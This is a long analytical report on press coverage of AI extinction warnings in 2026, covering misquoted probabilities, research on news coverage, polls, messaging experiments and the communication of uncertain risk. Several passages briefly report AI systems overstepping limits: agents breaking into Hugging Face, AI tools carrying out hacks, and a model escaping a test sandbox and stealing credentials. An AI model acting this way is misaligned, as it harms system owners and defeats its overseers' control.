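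Scher gave the right number, though he hedged it with "something like", but he misstated the outcome without any hedge. The difference may have seemed minor to him, because people at MIRI generally expect a superintelligence that takes power to kill everyone, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks humans could lose power and live.

TVW quoted Scher accurately and named him as the source. This is normally good practice, but the error still reached viewers, and a journalist could have caught it only by looking up the survey question. An expert's summary of someone else's research is worth checking even when the journalist has no reason to doubt the expert's honesty.

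### Tests, events and lost conditions

In April 2026 Anthropic demonstrated how well its model Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Observational Epidemiology (2026), a blog critical of the coverage, quotes Gary Marcus's reaction that "we were played". Marcus accepted that the demonstration was a proof of concept and that governments needed to prepare, but he didn't think it was the immediate threat that the media and the public took it for.

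Marcus was right that a demonstration is not an attack, and the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos could breach only small, weakly defended systems supports him about that model. But three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CBS News reports that within a few weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their AI tools had carried out hacks. Real intrusions were closer than a reader might have concluded from the criticism in April.

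Coverage of tests can also leave out real events. Financial Express described an Anthropic experiment in which a model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment for testing) and stole credentials. It correctly explained that such experiments don't show that today's systems can escape into the real world. But it didn't mention that OpenAI's agents had done something very similar in July, so readers could conclude that this happens only in simulations.

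News reports can drop a claim's conditions as easily as its date. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, about the prospect of AI designing its own successors. Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that the newswires were full of claims that the company had called for a pause in AI development. But in a passage quoted in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, the writer Cal Newport points out that Anthropic favoured slowing down "if it were possible", but suggested it would have to keep going as long as less cautious developers did.

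Newport thinks the reports left out what Anthropic intended to do. He suspects the company wanted to cause alarm and calls the strategy "doom trolling". Anthropic's motive is hard to establish, but a company that publishes a statement that it would want a slowdown under a certain condition can expect some headlines to omit the condition.

### Credulity, or a false choice

Several critics think that journalists believed Coxon and Hubinger too easily. Marcus makes the most useful version of this complaint. He points out that some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative, and Coxon was qualified to speak about only part of it, and he says the media "too rarely distinguishes" between these kinds of claims. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, so he was a good witness to what people there think, though his experience doesn't show that they are right.

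Hubinger's reply was good evidence for Coxon's testimony, since he confirmed that at least one senior colleague held such a view, but it added very little evidence about extinction. A news report can easily merge these claims by saying that Hubinger "backed up" Coxon without specifying which one he supported.

The science writer Philip Ball objects that journalists assumed AI's makers must know best. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." A better response would have been to ask Hinton how anyone could arrive at such a figure, because he had previously described these estimates as gut feeling.

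Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, claiming that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Industry insiders do have financial interests and may share assumptions that outsiders don't. Ball adds that most of their predictions have been wrong, but wrong predictions can't count only against people who are worried. In the 2022 tournament, both the AI experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

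Other critics changed the claims. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accuses the press of telling the public that software had become aware and was about to kill everyone. He says Coxon's main concern is that software "has gone sentient" and escaped control. Coxon had said that present models pose no risk of extinction, so Bode turned a warning about future systems into a claim about present ones. His criticism that Coxon offered no evidence that everyone would die is stronger.

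Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence", but he reports Hubinger's figure of more than 10% as 10% and changes "could" to "will". Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, tells readers that they have probably heard "we might just have 10 years left", which turns a more than 10% chance within ten years into a countdown. Even Marcus, in his full title, denies that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030, although Coxon and Hubinger had said only that it could.

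These examples suggest that alarmism is only one cause of such mistakes. A simplified claim is more frightening than the original and easier to ridicule, so it is useful both to people who want to raise alarm and to people who want to dismiss it.

Alex Kantrowitz complains in Big Technology that the public hears only about doom or marketing, which is nearly the opposite of Bode's complaint. Bode thinks the tech industry talked the press into panic, which is one of the two opinions Kantrowitz finds too common. But Kantrowitz also exaggerates slightly. He describes the first opinion as the belief that AI has "a good chance" of killing us all, and not everyone would call 10% a good chance.

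Both complaints can be true, because they may apply to different articles. An interviewer who says "wow" and moves on hasn't examined the evidence, and neither has a columnist who dismisses the warning because of who might profit from it.

The critics chose their examples, so the examples can't show how common the errors are. Financial Express did tell readers that there was "no hard data" behind the warnings. Finding out how often other outlets did the same would require checking a representative sample of articles against their original sources.

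### What studies of AI news have measured

Researchers have studied large samples of AI coverage, but mostly to find out which risks it mentions. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular, free English-language news sites, covering the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the six months after.

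They used software to label the kind of situation a phrase describes. For example, a sentence with the verb "warn" gets the label "Warning", along with labels for who is warning and about what. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the "Warning" label became three times as common relative to other labels.

Readers saw many more warnings about AI mainly because the sites published far more articles about it. The sites' combined output in the sample rose from an average of 132 articles a month in the first six months to 842 in the second. This implies that the number of articles with language about danger rose from about 300 to about 2,260. If the share of articles with such language had stayed at 37.7%, the second number would still have been about 1,900.

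Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences that contained language about danger. Before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and afterwards in about two thirds. In other sentences, AI was helping against a danger or there was no clear risk. The increase came mainly from concern about specific abuses, such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also rose, from roughly 15% of the sentences to almost 30%.

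The growth in coverage of unspecified threats supports the critics, because readers can't tell what evidence there is for a "danger of AI" if the article doesn't specify the danger. The growth in stories about fraud counts against the idea that stories about extinction displaced all other coverage. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

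*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used later data, also found much attention to tangible harms. The researchers collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model picked out the articles that described effects of AI, and a model then sorted the negative effects into risk categories.

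Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, though less so in Israel and India. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also gave them the most attention, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on malicious misuse. Two Americans who read a lot about "the risks of AI" could therefore have quite different risks in mind.

In Sweden, too, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term risks. Most articles made no central argument about risk. The OECD monitors media reports of AI incidents and hazards and has sorted them into 14 groups, with themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Its monitor is a poor measure of how much the media cover extinction risk, because an article about someone's p(doom) reports an opinion, not an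 incident.

These studies are good evidence that news about AI was not mostly about the end of the world, at least until late 2024. They can't show whether this had changed by September 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests that the politics of AI changed that month, after a backlash centred on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

They also measure topics, not whether a claim is a forecast or a recorded harm. An article that predicts mass unemployment and one that reports actual redundancies would both count as socioeconomic. An outlet could also devote most of its coverage to present harms and still misquote every forecast of extinction it printed.

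*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of AI coverage in three newspapers. The researchers warn against dismissing the coverage as hype and prefer to call it a drama in which journalists become participants. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Such comparisons help readers see how severe an outcome might be, but they can also make the evidence for danger from AI seem stronger than it is. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, but there is no equivalent record for superintelligence.

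### Headlines, sources and balance

Headline writers have little space and want people to read on. Coxon's long thread included a proposal for a temporary ban on making models more capable, but IBTimes Australia observed that "the extinction line is the one that traveled". Readers on X who shared that line had helped choose the story before many newspapers reported it.

Lack of space only partly excuses leaving the time window out of a headline, since it is usually worth two words. The CBS News headline has twelve words, and so does "Anthropic researcher puts chance AI kills everyone by 2036 at over 10%", which includes the date.

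Other news may also have affected how far the story spread. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's resignation with earlier ones that attracted less attention and noted that public opinion had since turned against data centres. In a recent survey it cites, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. Anger about electricity bills may have drawn more people to a story about extinction, a speculative risk, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

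Sourcing is a harder problem. Axios points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so employees often warn about progress that outsiders can't check. This gives reporters good reason to interview employees. But access to an unreleased model gives employees better evidence about that model, and much less evidence about whether a later superintelligence would kill people.

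The press has also long relied on a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research on 30 years of coverage, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that journalists favoured experts from industry over academics.

Media attention can then make someone seem like an authority. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon's Wikipedia page appeared the day after his post, because Wikipedia considers people notable if they have had significant coverage. A news editor who finds the page may take it as a reason to interview him, although it shows only that other editors already have.

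Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says reporters should disclose that two overlapping communities, rationalism and effective altruism, shape much of the debate about AI risk. Like disclosing that a source owns shares in an AI company, this would help readers weigh the source's views without implying that they are wrong. It would also help readers judge whether two people who agree reached their views independently. Coxon and Hubinger had been colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between strangers.

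Journalists often handle the question of whom to trust by quoting both sides. The news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who thinks the threat is real, and ran Marx's sceptical reply the next day. Both pieces were well argued, but neither represented the many AI researchers who think extinction is unlikely yet still worth serious work to prevent.

Quoting an opponent doesn't correct a factual mistake either. After Scher, TVW quoted the sceptic Yann LeCun, who warned that a few companies could control what people read and see. His concern is reasonable but unrelated to what the AI Impacts survey asked, so viewers heard a disagreement about AI without hearing the error about the survey corrected.

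### Coverage that kept the claims apart

Some outlets avoided the number. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) quoted Coxon's accusation against the companies in the headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. This was a sound choice for a story about Coxon's resignation, because he hadn't given a probability.

CBS News made the timing of the danger clearer in a follow-up published within two days of its first report. The word "grow" in the headline, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, shows that Coxon meant future systems. The page's summary quotes Coxon himself comparing AI's development to *Terminator*, a kind of comparison that critics often blame on the press.

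A Fox News post, reproduced by The Daily Wire, reported Coxon's warning that self-improving AI might be able to take over the world before the decade ends "if development isn't slowed down". The post kept the date and a condition, and it presented a takeover as a possible capability rather than a prediction. But it opened with "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON", which could draw readers' attention away from the careful wording that followed.

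Financial Express kept the most distinctions, although it left out the Hugging Face intrusion. It described Hubinger's figure as a personal view, gave the ten-year window, reported that he thought the risk from current models was low, and separated experiments from real events. However, it put quotation marks around a paraphrase of his post before quoting the post itself. Its clearest caution, that the figure was "not a scientific prediction", came late in the article.

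## How audiences respond to warnings and to reports of present harm

Several critics of the September coverage believe talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. "Attention" could mean what the public worries about, what newspapers print, what donors and governments fund, or what legislators pass laws on. Extinction warnings might reduce one of these kinds of attention to present harms but not the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

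The charge also has several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines separately. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that this distracts from present harms. A critic has to show both that the talk caused the increase and that the increase took something away from work on present harms. The first claim is doubtful because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The second is uncertain because AI companies worry a good deal about present harms that could damage their brands. But the article acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

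### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence concerns what people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

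The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines:

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

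The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 remained clearly different from zero. The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, in one study, also more worried about immediate harm.

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only result that favours the distraction claim, and it only just missed the usual threshold after the correction. The larger June study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi's June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely. The May study differed in two ways that might matter. Half its participants were British, and each person rated only one harm of each type instead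 of all of them.

The impact ratings are hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, although the end of humanity would be worse than biased software. They may have been rating how much an outcome mattered to them, or they may not have taken the question literally.

A rating scale also lets people report more worry about everything at once, whereas a ranking would force them to choose. The researchers collected rankings in the first two studies, but their main test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. They also measured reactions to five headlines, so the results can't show what months of coverage would do. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. This statement is more cautious than the article's title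 and fits the evidence better.

### News space, money and legislation

Because the researchers chose the headlines in the experiments, they could not find out whether an editor with room for one more story would have printed a warning about extinction instead of a report on biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the result is evidence against the idea that such warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how they affect institutions, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

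Studies of AI coverage up to 2024 give little support to the claim that stories about extinction take news space from stories about present harms. Outlets published far more about AI after ChatGPT's release, so stories about extinction could multiply without displacing stories about fraud. That argument is weaker for a single front page or a ten-minute interview, where one subject pushes out another.

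Spending on extinction prevention takes money from research on biased algorithms only if the money would otherwise have gone to that research. The research loses nothing if a donor would otherwise have given to malaria prevention, but if a government moves half of a fixed AI research budget to extinction prevention, the critics are right about that budget. Testing their claim would require following particular donors and budgets over time.

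The claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms is most plausible for legislators, because their time is limited. A UK House of Lords committee said that fears for humanity's existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That advice doesn't show that talk of extinction caused any law on a present harm to fail. Showing this would require comparing the bills that legislators took up before and after the warnings and finding out why they dropped some of them.

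The same article argues that poorer countries get too little attention in both the extinction debate and the usual list of present harms. If so, both sides of the comparison may be missing some harms, and surveys of Americans and Britons could not reveal the omission.

### Polls before and after September 2026

In September 2026, warnings of extinction from AI reached a huge audience within days. If those warnings displaced worry about present harms, polls should show that worry falling.

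Two American pollsters, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos, asked about AI's effects earlier in the year and again after the warnings. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the earlier result for one Quinnipiac question, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the later one. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports both Reuters/Ipsos results. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a third comparison, which goes back to 2023.

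| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? Liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| The same question, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The first two rows show no sign of distraction. Changes of two or three points could easily be chance in polls of this size (Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 people). The question about daily life is the better test, because someone who fears extinction might count that as a negative impact when answering the question about society. But the daily-life question covers AI's effects as a whole, so it could miss a shift in concern away from a particular harm, such as biased hiring.

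The rise among liberals may have begun well before September. YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of all American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov reported that it rose again during 2025. Opinion about AI in general followed a similar course. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A writer who compared 2026 only with 2025 would report a sharp turn against AI, although opinion had only returned to about its 2023 level.

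Party differences depend on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But in a mid-September Politico poll, 17% on each side said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Among all respondents, 20% saw a significant risk of this and another 26% a moderate one. Politico's pollster asked the question in six countries, and 55% to 65% of people in each chose one of these three answers, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

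The most alarming figure is from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race", so more people can agree that it worries them, and the gap between 73% and YouGov's 46% doesn't show that concern had risen. People's concern also doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might be very concerned because so much is at stake, while someone who puts it at 20% might be resigned to it.

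### What people rank first

Fewer people worry about extinction than about familiar harms. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

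When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The question doesn't separate present harm from future harm, since the first answer would also cover someone using AI to start a pandemic in the future.

People can also believe in a danger without treating it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken before the September warnings. In it, 27% said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

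The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can care about AI and still put two other issues first. The title also weakens "likely" to "could". But the gap is surprising if people meant their answers literally, since few issues could matter more than likely extinction. Some may have been expressing a general dislike of AI, or imagining extinction so far off that no election would affect it.

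### Do everyday harms mobilise people better?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want public pressure for rules that would reduce it. They work on public campaigns at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they study messages to use in that work.

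Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a rapid takeover by self-improving AI seem unrealistic. Finally, they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Other research supports each tendency, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain how people respond to warnings about AI.

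Their own experiment tested the messages but did not test the explanations. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and respondents picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about existential risk had the lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another.

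This method ranks messages well because respondents can't give them all top marks. But the scores are relative, so the lowest theme might still persuade many people if they saw it alone. Respondents also predicted their own behaviour, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average. A single line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, which scored about zero without it.

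The results also don't divide neatly into present and speculative harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about mental health, although AI-assisted weapons are a speculative risk and there are already reports of people harmed by conversations with chatbots. Messages about jobs did best, yet most of the job losses people fear are still a forecast. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Job messages may have done best because people already understood the danger of unemployment and could picture it happening to them.

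Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the public statement of May 2023 but stayed very low overall, and the summit at Bletchley Park had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

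The events of September 2026 count against the stronger claim that the public won't engage with extinction at all. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. These warnings came from insiders, one of whom had resigned, and followed a real intrusion by AI agents. A one-line message in a survey has no such source or event behind it. But approving of a slowdown in a poll takes less effort than writing to a legislator, so the poll doesn't show that warnings about extinction mobilise people better than warnings about jobs.

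The campaigners' plan also depends on whether laws against everyday harms help prevent catastrophic ones. Public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help catch more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that it might equally lead only to age limits for chatbots. In that case, the attention to present harms would have done little to reduce the risk of extinction and would have distracted people from it.

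### Moving people and informing them

A true story of present harm can move readers and still leave them with a less accurate idea of the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so the news about Raine may have led people to think such deaths are more common than they are. They still recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", because such stories make AI a more important political issue.

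Warnings of extinction can leave people much more certain of catastrophe than researchers are. In one poll, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 10% in the one from December 2024, and both figures covered a broader outcome. The poll can't show whether those Americans got their impression from the news. A campaigner might still count their certainty as a success, but anyone trying to inform the public should not.

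An article could accurately give Hubinger's figure, his ten-year window and the lack of data behind it, and still be a good article even if it left readers no more inclined to sign a petition.

Neither the headline experiments nor the message test measured understanding. Researchers could measure it by asking people who had just read an article whether the harm had already happened, whose estimate they had read and what period the estimate covered, then checking the answers against the article. This would work even for forecasts of extinction, because researchers don't need to know the true probability to check whether a reader understood the forecast.

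### False alarms

People might also stop listening if they hear frequent warnings and no disaster follows. Researchers have studied this mostly with weather warnings, and their results are mixed.

The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths. The data can't show directly that people had ignored the warnings, but *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less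 likely to take protective action. However, people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rates.

Other studies found a weaker effect or none. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier unnecessary evacuation orders had little influence on whether people left. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants received advice on when to salt icy roads. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly did not make people noticeably more willing to follow the advice.

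A warning system can remain useful despite many false alarms. About three in four American tornado warnings in the period Simmons and Sutter studied were false, but sheltering was still sensible because it takes a few minutes and can save a life.

These findings apply only partly to AI. A tornado warning covers a known place for up to about an hour, and everyone can then see whether a tornado came. A forecast of "more than 10% within the next decade" isn't a false alarm if humanity survives, although many people may treat it as one. Warnings with short deadlines are more likely to be treated this way. If Christiano's six months pass without a disaster, that won't refute his "reasonable chance", but some of his audience will probably discount the next warning.

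People who live with tornadoes see some warnings come true as well as some false alarms. Nobody would be left to learn from a correct warning of extinction, so the public will only ever see extinction warnings that did not come true. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of three decades. The chance of surviving all three is about 73% (0.9³), which leaves a total risk of about 27%, yet the survivors would have heard three decades of warnings without a catastrophe. They would be right to lower their estimate of the risk somewhat, but wrong to conclude that the danger had been imaginary. Smaller incidents can partly make up for this missing evidence, because they show whether people who warn about AI are right about things that can be checked.

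A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses part of an evening, whereas a country that halts AI development for years could lose medical advances and income. People might therefore tolerate far fewer false alarms about AI, but researchers can't determine how many from weather studies. Warnings about AI also come from many people with different track records, so one person's reckless forecast may reduce trust in someone more careful.

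The polls suggest that any loss of interest need not be permanent. Concern about extinction fell by ten points between 2023 and late 2024. That drop is consistent with warning fatigue, but the novelty of ChatGPT was also wearing off. Concern rose again in 2025, and in September 2026 most Americans were following the news about a slowdown.

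## How to state an uncertain catastrophic risk

A careful forecast can still mislead if readers misread its words or numbers. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, and some have tested their solutions on readers. The tests covered topics such as heat waves, unemployment and COVID-19, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a forecast of extinction.

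### Words alone

In March 1951, American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the warning, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

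Kent proposed giving a few expressions fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, with margins of 5 to 12 percentage points either way. He wanted to reserve "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

In that sense, "possible" correctly implies that there is no good basis for putting a number on the risk of extinction by AI. But the word covers everything from one chance in a million to near certainty. As Kent points out, it is possible for a three-legged horse to win a race. An official who is told only that extinction is possible still doesn't know whether to spend a thousand dollars or a billion on preventing it.

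Many of Kent's colleagues ignored his table or laughed at it, and according to the CIA's note on his essay, his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". Many organisations still prefer words, partly because a number can look more precise than the evidence behind it, according to *Verbal probabilities*. The article also points out that people interpret vague terms differently depending on how severe the outcome is, so "unlikely" may not mean the same for a headache as for human extinction.

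The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its probability terms fixed meanings, much as Kent proposed. It uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these terms as intended. They asked 223 volunteers at an American university to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few slightly altered, and estimate the intended probability. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

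The errors were worse for low probabilities. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, the same as for "unlikely". About half of these readers could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a confusing double negative, but answers to it did not differ systematically from answers to the other two.

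Most forecasts of extinction by AI are at this low end. If a journalist calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 3%, a typical reader might think the chance is one in three.

### Words with numbers

Budescu and colleagues also tried printing the number beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, and the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41%. Putting the number in the sentence helped more than providing a table, probably because few readers look up a word they think they know.

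*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, adding numbers raised the share who read the terms correctly from 27% to 40%, but most readers still misunderstood them.

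Some of the remaining confusion comes from definitions. Budescu found that people normally use "very likely" and "very unlikely" for wider ranges than the IPCC does, and he wants the IPCC to adjust its ranges to match ordinary usage. Organisations also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that the IPCC's "likely" goes up to 100%, while NATO's stops at 90%.

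The IPCC's scale has another problem when applied to AI. The table pairs some forecasts of AI catastrophe with the narrowest IPCC term that fits each. The forecasts cover different events and time windows, so they aren't directly comparable.

| IPCC term | Probability | A forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yampolskiy: 99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | – |
| Likely | 66–100% | – |
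| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Irving: about 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Worried group in the adversarial collaboration: 20% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters in the tournament: 0.38% |

The same term would cover an estimate of one in a billion and the superforecasters' estimate, which is nearly four million times as high. For most purposes, the difference between such small probabilities doesn't matter, but for extinction it could decide whether prevention is worth paying for. A scale for catastrophic risks would therefore need more terms below 1%.

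### Likelihood and confidence

Two forecasts of 10% can be based on very different evidence. One might come from thousands of similar cases and the other from argument alone. The IPCC therefore rates confidence on a separate scale from likelihood.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to rate confidence in a finding. Lead authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence describes how well a finding is supported and is not a probability. A finding held with low confidence has weak support but may still be true.

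IPCC authors should normally state a likelihood only if their confidence is high. If scientists understand a process poorly, the authors should report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know."

Under these rules, extinction by AI would probably be rated "limited evidence, low agreement" and given no probability. This would prevent anyone from mistaking a guess for a measurement, but it would not tell officials whether specialists are thinking of 0.01% or 10%, which they would want to know. A writer can avoid the problem by reporting the number as a survey result. "The median researcher who replied said 10%" is well supported, even though there is little evidence on whether 10% is right.

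The two scales can also confuse readers, since "low confidence" sounds like "probably false". The IPCC's likelihoods also don't all come from the same kind of calculation. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that these likelihoods express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to whichever statistical method the scientists used.

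### Ranges and trust

Scientists and journalists sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, that tested whether it does.

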